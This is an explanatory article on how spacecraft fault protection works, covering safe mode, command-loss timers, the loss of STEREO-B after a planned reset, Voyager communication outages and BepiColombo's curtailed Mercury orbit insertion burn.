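Suppose a tank can safely hold 30 bar, the threshold is 25 bar, and a stuck valve raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a second. The tank reaches its limit 50 seconds after crossing the threshold. A monitor that takes one reading a second and acts after ten readings above 25 bar has about 40 seconds to spare, but one that needs 60 readings acts too late.

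Designers also use the filter to let another monitor react first. For example, if the power system can correct a voltage dip within two seconds, a ten-second filter on the craft-wide monitor prevents that dip from shutting down the whole spacecraft.

The filter doesn't help with a broken sensor that gives a wrong reading every time. Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* lists faulty sensors among the causes of safe modes, because one can make a healthy telescope look as if it is failing. Some monitors therefore include logic to detect and ignore failed sensors. Controllers can also turn a monitor off, such as when the device it checks has no power or a planned activity would trip it.

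A subsystem such as the radio handles a fault itself if it can recover without affecting the rest of the spacecraft. The main computer handles faults that affect the whole spacecraft, and safe mode is its general-purpose response.

### The safe-mode response, step by step

JPL's spacecraft differ in design, but their safe-mode responses have these parts in common:

1. **Stop the running sequence.** A spacecraft normally works through a sequence, a stored list of commands from its controllers. The response cancels the list because later commands assume a healthy craft, and because the sequence may have caused the fault. A mistake in it could, for example, turn on more equipment than the power source can supply.
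2. **Shed non-essential loads.** A load is anything that draws power. Science instruments go off, while the main computer and the radio stay on. The Predator that crashed in Arizona did the opposite when its engine stopped: it saved power by switching off its satellite link.
3. **Take a thermally safe attitude.** Surfaces in sunlight can overheat while shaded ones become extremely cold, so the craft turns to an orientation that it can hold without damage. If its propellant froze, it could no longer turn, and its antenna would eventually drift away from Earth. Cassini's response pointed its main dish at the Sun.
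4. **Switch to a low-gain antenna and low data rates.** A high-gain antenna concentrates its signal in a narrow beam and has to point accurately at Earth. A low-gain antenna covers a much wider angle, so it can work even when the craft is pointing somewhere else.
5. **Wait.** The craft holds this state and reports on its own condition until controllers intervene.

The fourth step makes communication much slower. Seen from Saturn, Earth can be up to 6° from the Sun, and the beam from Cassini's 4 m dish was less than 1° wide, so a dish pointed at the Sun would usually miss Earth. The low-gain antenna can still reach Earth, but its signal is far weaker.

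A receiver needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit. If the received power is $P$ and the data rate is $R$, each bit carries energy $P/R$, so the rate has to fall in proportion to the power. If a craft normally sends 100,000 bits a second and its signal becomes 5,000 times weaker, it can send only 20 bits a second. A one-megabyte image that took 80 seconds would then take more than four and a half days, but a 2,000-bit report on temperatures and voltages would take only 100 seconds.

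When Cassini entered safe mode in November 2010, it stopped sending science data and transmitted only engineering data, according to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. Engineers thought the craft was unlikely to resume full operations before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan on 11 November, but 53 more Titan flybys were planned.

### A shorted generator on Cassini

Cassini ran on three radioisotope thermoelectric generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. Morgan describes what the craft would do if one of them short-circuited.

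Safe mode alone could not deal with this fault. The software that runs it is in the main computer, which would lose power along with everything else. The first reaction therefore has to come from the power system itself:

1. The voltage drops below the threshold and stays there for the length of the persistence filter.
2. The power system isolates all three generators with diodes, components that let current flow in only one direction.
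3. It turns off all non-essential loads and brings the voltage back under control.
4. It turns on the essential equipment, including the main computer, and sets three flags to record that the voltage failed.

Once the main computer is running, it takes over. It reads the flags, checks each generator, reconnects the healthy ones and clears the flags. Then it runs safe mode, in which it turns off the instruments, switches the radio to low data rates and the low-gain antenna, and sends fresh commands to the main radio units in case the power failure left them in the wrong state.

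The power system isolates all three generators even when only one has failed, because a healthy generator could feed its current into the short and the system has to act before the computer loses its memory. Finding the failed generator can then wait until the voltage is stable.

Shedding loads is just as important. Suppose each generator supplied 250 W and the craft was using 700 W. The two working generators could supply only 500 W, so the voltage would collapse again if everything were switched back on. If the essential equipment needed 300 W, the craft could run in safe mode indefinitely with 200 W to spare.

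### What designers automate and what they leave to people

Cassini's controllers could not have saved its memory from Earth, so the power response had to be automatic. Morgan's general rule is to automate a response only if controllers cannot practically handle the fault or cannot handle it in time. If a fuel tank is 20 degrees above freezing and cooling by half a degree a day, controllers have 40 days to study the problem. An automatic response would save them little effort, and a bad sensor could trigger it by mistake.

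In either case, people diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal work. A fault can have many causes, and engineers find the right one by comparing hundreds of measurements with past data and design documents. The spacecraft has to keep a log detailed enough for them to reconstruct what happened. After a safe mode, the software does not restart a sequence it canceled unless the sequence contains a critical event that the craft has to complete on time, such as an engine burn to enter orbit.

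People can also make mistakes during recovery. In April 2024 TESS, a NASA telescope that searches for planets around other stars, went into safe mode twice. Popular Science attributes the second event to a botched restart after the first. The telescope resumed work on 3 May, while engineers were still investigating the cause of the original fault.

Spacecraft could do some of the diagnosis themselves. A research poster from JPL calls the current fault-protection architecture "not sustainable as increased autonomy is desired" and proposes a test environment for alternatives. One alternative compares sensor readings with a software model of the hardware. When they conflict, the program drops the assumption that one component is working and checks whether the other readings now agree with the model.

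For example, suppose one thermometer on a tank reads −40°C, two others read 15°C, and the heater is drawing its normal current. A faulty heater wouldn't explain why the thermometers disagree, but a fault in the first thermometer would explain all the readings, so that thermometer has probably failed. This method of diagnosis depends on an accurate model of the spacecraft, and after decades of flight the spacecraft may no longer match the model.

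Designers also assume that only one fault happens at a time. If another monitor raises an alarm while a response is running, the software treats it as a symptom of the first fault. A shorted generator, for instance, could cause low voltage, cold instruments and a silent transmitter within minutes, and three separate responses might interfere with each other. The assumption also keeps testing manageable, because 20 kinds of fault make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the order of the faults could matter too.

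The drawback is that the craft may treat an unrelated second fault as a symptom of the first. JPL reduces this risk by designing the hardware so that a single failure can't spread to the backup unit or another subsystem.

Finally, JPL designs fault responses to turn themselves off after running through to their final action, so that a false alarm can't trigger them endlessly. Without this rule, a voltage sensor stuck at a low reading would trigger the same response again each time it finished, and the craft would keep shutting itself down and undoing its controllers' work. Once a response is off, the craft has no automatic protection against a real fault of that kind until controllers turn the response back on. The one exception is the response to a long silence from Earth, which repeats until a command arrives.

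These rules don't require fault protection to guard against design errors, sabotage or controller mistakes, though designers may add such protection where practical. Safe mode may still limit the damage. For example, a mistaken command that overloads the power supply will trip the same voltage monitor as a broken generator.

### How often it happens and how long it lasts

Pujari and colleagues analyzed a JPL database of 240 safe modes on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, starting with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Safe modes were 245 days apart on average in their fitted model, and recovery took an average of about 56 hours. A typical craft would thus spend roughly 1% of its time recovering.

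They used a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe the time until something fails. The chance that the next safe mode has happened by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\theta)^{\beta}}$$

where $\theta$ sets the time scale and $\beta$ shows whether the event becomes more or less likely as time passes. For the gaps, $\theta$ was 228 days and $\beta$ was 0.87. The curve gives a 16% chance of another safe mode within 30 days, 50% within 150 days and 80% within 400 days. For recoveries, $\theta$ was 59 hours and $\beta$ was 1.14, so 30% end within a day and about 72% within three days.

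A $\beta$ below one means that safe modes become less likely as time passes since the last one. After a year without one, the chance of a safe mode in the next 30 days falls from 16% to 10%. Pujari (2018) makes this point in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, but finds that a more complex curve suggests the reverse.

The pattern may also come from combining different spacecraft. A craft that enters safe mode often contributes many short gaps and a reliable one a few long ones, so the combined rate can appear to fall even if each craft's own rate never changes. Safe-mode rates do vary widely between spacecraft. By November 2010, Cassini had entered safe mode twice in more than six years at Saturn, compared with about nine times expected from the average gap. One Mars mission in the database averaged 186 days between events.

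The data also leave out some of the worst cases, because the analysis excluded "cascading" safe modes, where one leads to another. Some recovery times were missing or uncertain. Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, entered safe mode twice during a single flyby on 4 April 2025 (SatNews, 2025). Its instruments shut down as designed and collected no more data on that pass.

The length of an outage depends partly on when controllers notice it. Pujari and colleagues count an outage from the moment the craft enters safe mode until it resumes normal work, including the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the repair and the time commands take to travel. They simulated a proposed Mars orbiter that would contact Earth every three days. If it entered safe mode just after one contact, controllers would not know for nearly three days.

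Mission planners have to allow for more downtime than average. In 99.7% of a million simulated six-year missions, the orbiter's downtime was less than about 4% of the mission. That limit is more than 80 days, which matters for a craft whose low-thrust engine has to run for weeks or months at a time to reach Mars. More frequent contacts would shorten the outages but require more antenna time and staff.

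### Two days of silence from Voyager 1

On 18 October 2026, NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas at three sites around the world, tried to detect a signal from Voyager 1 and found none. A second attempt 24 hours later also failed. The signal reappeared on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to fix the problem, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*.

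A signal took nearly 24 hours to travel between Earth and NASA's Voyager 1 probe. A command sent immediately after the first failed contact would have reached the probe on 19 October, and the earliest reply would have reached Earth on the 20th. The signal that ended the silence must have left Voyager 1 at about the time such a command would have arrived.

JPL has established that one group of Voyager 1's thrusters went offline and that its backups turned on. Voyager's fault protection switches to the backups automatically if the computers detect a problem with the active thrusters. It also puts the spacecraft in a stable configuration and pauses normal operations. Howell (2026) describes this as "a sort of safe mode" in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*.

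When JPL published its account on 29 October, engineers were still investigating why the signal had disappeared. The thrusters keep Voyager's antenna pointing at Earth, so a fault in one group could have let the beam drift away until the backups corrected it. This would explain why the signal disappeared and then returned, but the investigation has not confirmed it.

A spacecraft's signal can also seem to vanish because the craft has changed how it transmits. In October 2024, a command to turn on a heater tripped Voyager 1's fault protection. The craft lowered its data rate to save power, which changed the signal that antennas on Earth had to look for, according to ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*. Engineers found the signal, but the next day it seemed to stop entirely. They suspected that fault protection had tripped twice more and switched the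 craft to a weaker transmitter, which it had not used since 1981, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter*.

In 2024 Voyager 1 was still transmitting, but its protective response had made its signal harder to detect. JPL has not established whether the spacecraft stopped transmitting in October 2026 or sent a signal that the antennas missed. The mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, said the team had never seen the spacecraft do anything like this.

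## How does a spacecraft respond when Earth falls silent?

Voyager 1's controllers stopped receiving the spacecraft's signal. A spacecraft can also stop receiving commands, which is harder to repair from Earth because controllers can't send it a fix. The spacecraft has to detect the failure and try to restore the link itself.

### What the command-loss timer assumes

The command-loss timer on JPL's spacecraft usually runs for several days, according to Morgan, and each command resets it. If controllers make contact every day, a five-day timer reaches zero only after about five failed contacts in a row.

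The software then acts as if the fault is aboard. The receiver may have broken, the antenna may be pointing the wrong way, or a mistaken command may have turned off a radio. A failed ground antenna would also cause silence, but the spacecraft can't repair that. Switching to a backup receiver when the fault is on the ground loses some work, but a spacecraft that does nothing when the fault is aboard may never receive another command.

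### Cassini's search for a working link

When Cassini's timer reached zero, its software worked through the equipment that might have failed:

1. It put the craft into safe mode and waited 15 hours.
2. It ran further groups of commands, which swapped radio units and antennas and changed the craft's pointing. After each group it waited five to seven hours.
3. If no command had arrived by the end, it switched to the backup main computer and began again.

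Any command that got through stopped the search. The craft then stayed in the configuration that had received it, since that one evidently worked.

Controllers used each wait to try to reach the craft in its new configuration. Suppose a signal takes 80 minutes to travel between Saturn and Earth. When Cassini switches to another radio unit, controllers can't detect the change until 80 minutes later. If they then need two hours to find the signal and prepare a command, and the command takes another 80 minutes to arrive, it reaches Cassini four hours and 40 minutes after the switch. A five-hour wait leaves 20 minutes to spare. With a four-hour wait, the craft would already have switched to another configuration, which might not be able to receive the command.

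In general, if $T$ is the travel time one way and $P$ is the time controllers need, the wait $W$ has to satisfy

$$W \ge 2T + P$$

Cassini's waits would be far too short for Voyager 1, whose signals take nearly 24 hours each way. If Voyager 1 waited seven hours in each configuration, a command sent in reply to the first would arrive during the seventh. Controllers who know the schedule could time commands to arrive during each configuration, but they would still wait nearly two days to learn whether one had worked.

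Long waits also slow the search. A craft with two receivers and three antennas, for example, has six combinations to try. If it waits 15 hours on the first and six hours on each of the others, it reaches the sixth after 39 hours. If it waits 15 hours on each, it takes 75 hours. The delay matters because a craft whose antenna has drifted away from Earth may also be losing sunlight on its solar panels.

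### Why this response never stops

JPL's other fault responses can safely turn themselves off after running, because controllers can turn them back on. If the command-loss response turned itself off, controllers couldn't turn it back on, because the craft can't receive commands.

Repeating the search also helps when the cause is temporary. A configuration that failed on the first pass because a ground antenna was out of service may work on the second. A false alarm is also easy to end, since a single command stops the loop. However, each pass switches equipment off and on, which can break an old component.

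### Silence that everyone expects

The assumption behind the timer is wrong when controllers are silent on purpose. The usual reason is superior solar conjunction, when a spacecraft passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. The Sun emits strong radio noise, and the gas around it distorts signals that pass nearby. Dan Ossing, the STEREO mission's operations manager, says in *Saving NASA's STEREO-B* (Frazier, 2015) that most deep-space missions face this for only a day or so. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for longer, about two weeks roughly every two years.

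Before a gap like this, controllers can load the commands the craft will need and schedule them by its onboard clock. They can also set the command-loss timer to run longer than the expected silence. If the gap lasts 14 days and the timer is set to five days, a healthy craft will start swapping its radios on the fifth day. Setting the timer to 20 days prevents that, but if a receiver fails during the gap, the craft will take up to 20 days to react.

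Near the edges of the gap, some commands get through and others don't. One defence is to send the same harmless command many times. Controllers of the two STEREO spacecraft began each contact with ten test commands and later raised this to 30, according to Ossing, Wilson and colleagues in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*. If each command independently had a 10% chance of arriving, all ten would fail 35% of the time, but all 30 would fail only 4% of the time. Bursts of solar noise would make the real improvement smaller.

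Controllers can also keep a timer from expiring when the fault is in ground equipment. In October 2018, the transmitter on one of NASA's large antennas was out of service for two days in a row. On the second day, a European Space Agency antenna sent STEREO-A the commands that kept one of its timers from expiring, according to NASA's *STEREO MOC Status Report* (2018).

### A timer that nobody could change

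NASA launched STEREO-A and STEREO-B in October 2006 to study the Sun from two sides. One orbits slightly faster than Earth and the other slightly slower, so each drifts away from Earth by about 22° a year. The mission had to last two years, with a goal of five, but after eight years both spacecraft were still working and were about to pass behind the Sun.

Each spacecraft had two command-loss timers. Controllers could adjust or disable the software timer. The hardware timer expired after 72.332 hours without a command, and nobody could change its length or effects after launch. Ossing and colleagues explain that engineers chose about three days to suit the weeks after launch, when a spacecraft might need a maneuver every few days to avoid hitting Earth.

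When the hardware timer expired, it shut down the science instruments, rebooted the main computers and the radio, reduced heating, and turned off the star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of stars to work out the craft's orientation. In almost eight years of daily contact, the timer had never expired on either spacecraft.

While the STEREO spacecraft were behind the Sun, their command-loss timers would expire every three days. STEREO-A faced 105 days without commands, enough for 35 resets, and STEREO-B faced 60 days, enough for 20.

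The main antenna could also overheat. As the Sun and Earth moved closer together in each spacecraft's sky, the dish focused sunlight on its small receiver, and engineers expected damage at around 170°C. Controllers therefore had to point each dish several degrees away from Earth and use the weak outer parts of its beam, which cut the data rate from the normal 720 kilobits a second to 10 or less. On STEREO-A the restriction would last about 15 months, most of it outside the blackout.

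Both spacecraft were also losing their gyroscopes, which measure how fast a craft is turning. By early 2014, one of the two sets on each craft had failed and the other was badly worn, so controllers kept the worn set off and relied on the star tracker. A reset would turn off the star tracker, and if it was slow to find its stars again, the software would turn on the worn gyroscopes.

Engineers couldn't change the reset, so they changed what happened right after it. They made the computer load its normal software, because the original safe mode depended on the gyroscopes. If a startup sequence then found that the date fell within the blackout, the craft would roll around the line to the Sun once every 72 minutes, which evened out the push of sunlight and reduced the need to fire thrusters. The craft would start on the main dish, switch to a smaller antenna after 24 hours and to another after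 48, and reset again soon after 72.

### The test

The team had a simulator with copies of the spacecraft's computers, but it couldn't fully reproduce a hardware reset, so they decided to rehearse on the actual spacecraft while they could still communicate with them. STEREO-A's rehearsal in July 2014 revealed minor problems, which the team corrected before testing STEREO-B.

On 28 September 2014, controllers commanded a reset of STEREO-B. The star tracker took 12 minutes to find its stars, so the software turned on the gyroscopes, then turned them off two hours later. Controllers had seen slow starts before and continued with the plan. For the next three days they listened but sent no commands, and the spacecraft behaved as planned.

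The timer expired on schedule at 17:50 UTC on 1 October, according to NASA's *STEREO MOC Status Report* (2014). A weak signal appeared after the reset and soon faded. Controllers heard nothing at the next nine contacts. On 5 October, still without a signal, they sent commands at several data rates and then declared an emergency to get more time on the largest antennas.

### What went wrong

About ten days after the loss, radio scientists reprocessed a recording of the last contact and recovered a few packets of data. The packets showed that the star tracker had again been slow and that the software had turned on the gyroscopes. Within seconds, one gyroscope failed but kept sending measurements that were noisy and probably wrong in a consistent direction.

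Engineers reconstructed the rest from simulations. NASA's slides on the loss describe the likely sequence:

1. The faulty gyroscope reported that the craft was turning when it was not.
2. The software tried to stop this imaginary turn by speeding up the reaction wheels, spinning wheels whose changes of speed turn the craft. The reading didn't change.
3. When the wheels reached their maximum speed, the software fired the thrusters to slow them. It was still correcting for the false reading, so the thrusters made the craft spin.
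4. The thruster firing stopped at its seven-minute limit, with the craft spinning fast.
5. The spin settled with the solar panels edge-on to the Sun. The battery ran down within hours, the propellant froze, and eventually the battery did too.

This sequence is not certain. *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (Cowing, 2014) reproduces an early NASA explanation in which the software might instead have detected the bad gyroscope and switched to its simple Sun sensors, which should have kept the solar panels lit. But when controllers found the spacecraft again in 2016, it was spinning and its propellant was frozen, which fits the version in which the software relied on the gyroscope.

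An earlier gyroscope failure on the mission had been harmless. The false readings pulled the craft several degrees off its normal orientation, but fault protection stopped using the gyroscopes within about a minute, and the star tracker supplied good readings. In October, the reset meant to restore contact had just turned off the star tracker, the sensor that would have saved the craft.

### Was the test a mistake?

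The test directly caused the loss. If controllers had sent a single command during the three days of silence, the timer would have restarted and the spacecraft would not have reset on 1 October. STEREO-B could have collected data until at least January 2015, when its blackout was due to begin.

Skipping the test would only have postponed the danger, because the spacecraft would have reset 20 times behind the Sun. If, for illustration, each reset had a 5% chance of combining a slow star tracker with a gyroscope failure, the chance of surviving all 20 would have been $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. At 1% per reset, it would have been 82%. Nobody had enough data to know the real figure, but the star tracker had been slow after both resets in the test, and the gyroscopes were near the end of their lives.

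A failure behind the Sun would also have been harder to explain. Engineers understood the October failure because an antenna happened to be recording at the time. If the spacecraft had failed in February 2015, they would have heard nothing and had to guess whether the cause was the radio, the battery or the gyroscopes.

The loss also gave the team time to protect STEREO-A. Ossing and colleagues added software to keep bad gyroscope readings out of the control system and cut the limit on automatic thruster firings from seven minutes to 95 seconds. They also made the startup sequence turn on the transmitter, after finding that the spacecraft would otherwise stay silent if a fault left the transmitter off. *Journey 'Round the Sun*, by Ossing, Kucera and colleagues, describes how the team set the star tracker to run colder in December 2014, which may help an ageing camera find its stars.

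STEREO-A entered its blackout on 24 March 2015, and controllers received its first data on 26 June, after the 31st reset. As on STEREO-B, the star tracker was slow after that reset and the gyroscopes came on for two hours. They did not fail this time, so the flight did not test the new protection against a bad gyroscope. One reaction wheel had stopped responding, and the spacecraft had gone through four low-voltage shutdowns, which the team also blamed on the resets. Controllers restarted the wheel in July, and normal science resumed in November.

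The strongest criticism of the test is about its timing. The slow star tracker on 28 September showed that the next reset might depend on a worn gyroscope. Controllers could have stopped the test by command and built the extra protection first. But they would have had less than four months before the blackout, and they had no specific sign that the gyroscope was about to fail. The team treated slow starts as normal because the star tracker had always recovered.

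### Finding STEREO-B, and losing it again

Controllers had some reason to think they could recover STEREO-B. In 1998 the SOHO solar observatory had lost power in a similar spin, and controllers revived it after its orbit brought sunlight back onto its panels. But STEREO-B was much further away, at 189 million miles from Earth by the end of 2015, compared with about a million for SOHO.

At that distance a signal took more than half an hour to make the round trip. Controllers normally sweep through a range of frequencies until the spacecraft's receiver locks on, which takes a minute or two. The long delay made that impractical, so engineers developed a sweep of about ten seconds for each part of the range. They also had to search an area of sky, because the thrusters might have pushed the craft off its predicted path.

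Whenever sunlight gave the craft some power, its computers started automatically and probably drained the battery before it could charge. Controllers therefore used two of their three weekly sessions to send commands turning equipment off, and the third to try to turn on the transmitter. Frazier explains that the designers had required a command for this because the transmitter was powerful enough to endanger people if it came on by accident during construction or launch. Because of this 2006 safety measure, the spacecraft could not signal automatically in 2015 when it had power.

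On the 25th attempt, NASA's antennas picked up a strong signal from the spacecraft at 22:27 UTC on 21 August 2016, more than 22 months after losing contact. Controllers listened for several hours to work out how the spacecraft was moving, then switched off the transmitter's high voltage to save the battery (Fox, 2016, *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission*).

Over the next 22 days the team warmed the frozen propellant, reloaded software over a link that returned only 35 bits a second, and fired the thrusters to slow the spin. The star tracker located its stars, and the spin slowed but remained too fast for the reaction wheels to take over. The antenna drifted out of position. The last data arrived on 18 September and the last trace of a signal on 23 September.

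Ossing and colleagues say they were also hurt twice because they could not switch off the onboard software's automatic behavior, first when it spun up the wheels and later when they could no longer communicate. They recommend a short command that turns off all such behavior and gets through even at the lowest data rates. Without it, the software may undo controllers' commands even when the spacecraft is responding to them.

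The team revised its plan, wrote and tested 61 procedures, and resumed daily attempts in August 2017. NASA ended the effort after a last attempt on 17 October 2018, four years after the loss. At last report, three of the 11 battery cells were out of use, and the spacecraft probably still had about 42 kg of frozen propellant aboard.

### Should controllers be able to change the timer?

Ossing and colleagues recommend that future missions let controllers change the length of the hardware timer after launch. On STEREO, they would have set it long enough to prevent every reset during the blackout. They also want controllers to be able to change what the reset does, so that it doesn't have to turn off a star tracker the craft has come to depend on.

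A fixed timer has the advantage that nobody can set it wrongly. If controllers enter 2,000 hours when they mean 200, a spacecraft with a broken receiver will wait 83 days before looking for a backup. STEREO's hardware reset could also work after the main computer had failed, whereas an adjustable setting must be stored in memory that a fault might corrupt. A designer could let controllers lengthen the timer to cover a blackout but have it return to its normal length on a set date, so that the spacecraft isn't left unprotected for the rest of its life.

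The same team suggested avoiding the silence altogether by having all NASA spacecraft share an emergency frequency, so that one with a clear view could relay a command to another. MAVEN, which was orbiting Mars, might have sent the one command a day that would have kept STEREO's timers from expiring.

### A correction that runs on a calendar

Voyager 2 had a different kind of protection when it lost contact with Earth in July 2023. On 21 July, controllers sent it planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna about 2° away from Earth, so it could no longer receive commands or return data. Signals from Earth took about 18.5 hours to reach it.

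Voyager 2 realigns its antenna with Earth several times a year, and its program scheduled the next realignment for 15 October. JPL expected that to restore contact, which would have limited the silence to 86 days. In early August, antennas around the world picked up a faint trace of its signal, which showed that the spacecraft was still working. Controllers then used the large dish near Canberra to send a powerful signal commanding the spacecraft to turn its antenna back toward Earth. Data began arriving again 37 hours later, on 4 August.

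A scheduled realignment doesn't depend on detecting a lost link, so a planned silence can't set it off by mistake. It also corrects pointing errors that nobody has noticed. The interval between realignments limits how long such an error can last, but shortening it means turning the craft more often, which uses propellant and interrupts observations. Turning the antenna towards Earth can't fix a failed receiver, so a spacecraft that realigns on a schedule still needs a command-loss timer.

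## When is stopping and waiting the wrong response?

Safe mode and the command-loss timer both make a spacecraft stop what it is doing. For a probe coasting between planets, that usually means losing a few days of work. But a probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine near the closest point of its path to enter orbit. If it stops to wait for instructions instead, it flies past undamaged, but it may not have enough propellant to come back, and the mission could be lost.

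### The rule for critical events

An engine burn like this is a critical event because it must happen at a fixed time and the craft cannot easily repeat it. JPL reverses its usual priorities for critical events, as Morgan explains. Fault protection normally protects the craft's essential functions first, then its performance and supplies, and only then tries to avoid disrupting planned work. During a critical event, the fault responses must ensure that the event happens when required, and the craft's own safety ranks lower until the event is over.

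JPL's designers first ask whether a fault interferes with the command sequence the craft is running. A fault is "non-interfering" if neither it nor the response to it disturbs the sequence, and the sequence doesn't disturb the response. The craft can then respond without stopping the sequence, for example by switching to a camera's backup heater while the engine keeps firing.

A stuck engine valve is an "interfering" fault, because the craft can't repair the engine and run it at the same time. What happens next depends on the sequence:

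- If an ordinary sequence is running, the software can cancel it and leave the restart to controllers, as it does after a safe mode.
- If a critical sequence is running, it waits until the fault response has finished and then continues, with no command from Earth.

Suppose a valve sticks ten minutes into a space probe's 40-minute braking burn, and the software needs three minutes to switch to a backup engine. The burn ends three minutes late and a little farther from the planet, where braking is less effective, but the probe still gets into orbit. If the same fault interrupted a practice burn months earlier, the probe would abandon the burn and wait.

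The rule only helps if the response is quick. Suppose 30 minutes of thrust would be just enough for capture and the engine can't usefully run beyond the planned end of the burn. The fault responses can then take no more than ten minutes in total. Cassini's search for a working link, which began with a 15-hour wait, would have far exceeded that limit. Designers therefore need short responses for critical events, and they may have to turn off some monitors until the event is over.

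Reaching orbit can matter more than protecting the craft, because an intact probe that has missed its planet may be worth very little. If continuing with a fault had a 10% chance of destroying the craft, and stopping had a 90% chance of missing the orbit, continuing would clearly be better. Stopping is better if the craft can easily try again, or if the fault makes the maneuver itself harmful, such as when an engine is pushing in the wrong direction.

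### BepiColombo's arrival at Mercury

BepiColombo, a joint mission of the European Space Agency (ESA) and its Japanese counterpart, JAXA, left Earth in October 2018. Its two orbiters, ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter and Japan's Mio, were attached to a transfer module that supplied power and propulsion. The module separated on 3 September 2026. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026) reports that the remaining craft then entered safe mode, adjusted its attitude, reconfigured itself and reported to Earth. Safe mode did no harm that day because the craft was coasting.

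On 21 November BepiColombo had to brake to enter orbit around Mercury. Parsonson (2026), in *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite “Software Glitch”*, reports that the craft turned at 16:51 UTC to prepare for the burn, and that this cut its link to Earth, as planned. At 18:24 it fired four thrusters about 635 km above the surface for a burn meant to last 37 minutes.

When the signal returned, controllers in Darmstadt, Germany, saw that BepiColombo was in safe mode and that the burn had ended early, according to ESA's *Latest updates* (2026). CBS News' *Spacecraft overcomes glitch to reach Mercury's orbit after 8-year journey*, citing ESA, reports that the craft had achieved about 77% of the planned change in speed. The craft was safe, but controllers didn't yet know whether it was orbiting Mercury or flying past.

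They worked that out from tracking data. *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (Emily B, 2026) puts the announcement at midnight UTC, five hours and 36 minutes after ignition. BepiColombo was circling Mercury once every 75 hours instead of the planned 58.

ESA traced the problem to a software glitch. More detail comes from HeadTopics' *BepiColombo reaches Mercury orbit after thruster burn cut short by software glitch*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, so it is weaker evidence than ESA's own account. According to the digest:

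- The burn stopped after 28 minutes. This fits the 77% figure, since 28 minutes is 76% of 37.
- The guidance software and the thruster controls fell out of step. This produced an abnormally strong command, which interrupted the burn.
- ESA later calculated that the glitch had a one-in-six chance of occurring.
- The problem was among the scenarios that engineers had simulated, but the mission team did not use it in its training runs.

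The broad cause is therefore well established, and CBS News also places the fault in attitude guidance and thruster control. On 2 December, Emily B reported that ESA and the manufacturer, Airbus, were still working on the full explanation.

Only the software aboard could have restarted the engine in time to save the burn. Controllers could not have done it from Earth, even with a working link, because a signal took about ten minutes each way. If the burn stopped at 18:52, controllers in Darmstadt would have learned of it at about 19:02, a minute after the burn was due to end. A command sent immediately would have arrived at about 19:12, when the craft was already thousands of kilometres further from Mercury.

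### Why a shortened burn was enough

BepiColombo arrived at Mercury unusually slowly. ESA had spent eight years slowing it with electric propulsion and nine flybys of Earth, Venus and Mercury, according to Clubic's *BepiColombo a écourté son freinage mais orbite autour de Mercure*. ESA calls the method "weak stability capture" and says that some craft had used it at the Moon, but none had used it to enter orbit around another planet. Frank Budnik, who manages the mission's flight dynamics, said that Mercury would hold such a craft temporarily, for several orbits. The burn was supposed to make the capture permanent.

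The speeds show how much room this left. A craft at distance $r$ from a planet's center, on an orbit whose longest diameter is $2a$, moves at

$$v = \sqrt{GM\left(\frac{2}{r} - \frac{1}{a}\right)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the planet's mass. An object 635 km above Mercury escapes if it moves at 3,785 m/s or more. A 58-hour orbit whose lowest point is at that height needs a speed there of 3,684 m/s, and a 75-hour orbit needs 3,700 m/s. The lost nine minutes of thrust therefore left the craft only about 16 m/s too fast, and it was still 85 m/s below the speed at which it would have escaped.

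A faster arrival would have made the same fault much more serious. The table assumes that a craft brakes in one instant at 635 km and aims for the 58-hour orbit, and it ignores the Sun's gravity. It compares a full burn with one that achieves 77% of the planned change:

| Approach speed far from Mercury | Speed at 635 km | After a full burn | After 77% | Result of the short burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
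| Almost 0 | 3,785 m/s | 3,684 m/s | 3,707 m/s | In orbit |
| 1,000 m/s | 3,915 m/s | 3,684 m/s | 3,737 m/s | In orbit |
| 2,000 m/s | 4,281 m/s | 3,684 m/s | 3,821 m/s | Flies past |

BepiColombo was close to the case in the first row. A craft in the third row would have had to lose nearly 500 m/s to enter orbit, so the last quarter of its burn would have determined whether it was captured.

The plan also spread the braking over many short burns near the lowest point of each orbit. During a single long burn, the craft would climb away from Mercury with its engines still running, and the same thrust would shrink the orbit less, an effect called "gravity loss". Tangermann (2026), in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*, quotes Budnik: "Each new manoeuvre is based on the previous ones." The team had always planned to measure the orbit after the first burn and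 recalculate the rest, so it could fit the later burns to the 75-hour orbit without adding any.

According to HeadTopics, the shortfall still left the highest point of the orbit about 10,000 km further out than planned, and ESA acknowledged having less margin for further problems. Ignacio Tanco, the flight operations director, said the team had been rather lucky. If Mercury had not captured the craft, controllers could have steered it back for another attempt, but that would have used so much propellant that it would have been hard to reach an orbit good enough for science.

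### Should the burn have stopped?

Under JPL's rule, a critical sequence would have waited for the fault response and then continued. BepiColombo, which is not a JPL craft, was in safe mode with its burn unfinished when contact returned. Resuming the burn would have recovered some of the missing thrust, though the craft would have been further from Mercury by then and the braking less effective.

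There was also a reason for BepiColombo to stop, since an abnormally strong thruster command can mean that a craft is about to spin. STEREO-B was probably lost because its thrusters kept firing in response to a bad gyroscope reading. If BepiColombo had restarted with the same two programs still out of step, it might have produced the same command again, perhaps with worse results.

A middle course would be to stop the thrusters for a few seconds, check the craft's attitude against the stars, and resume if it is pointing the right way. That would suit a brief software mismatch, where nothing is broken, but not a leaking valve, so the software would need some way to tell the two apart.

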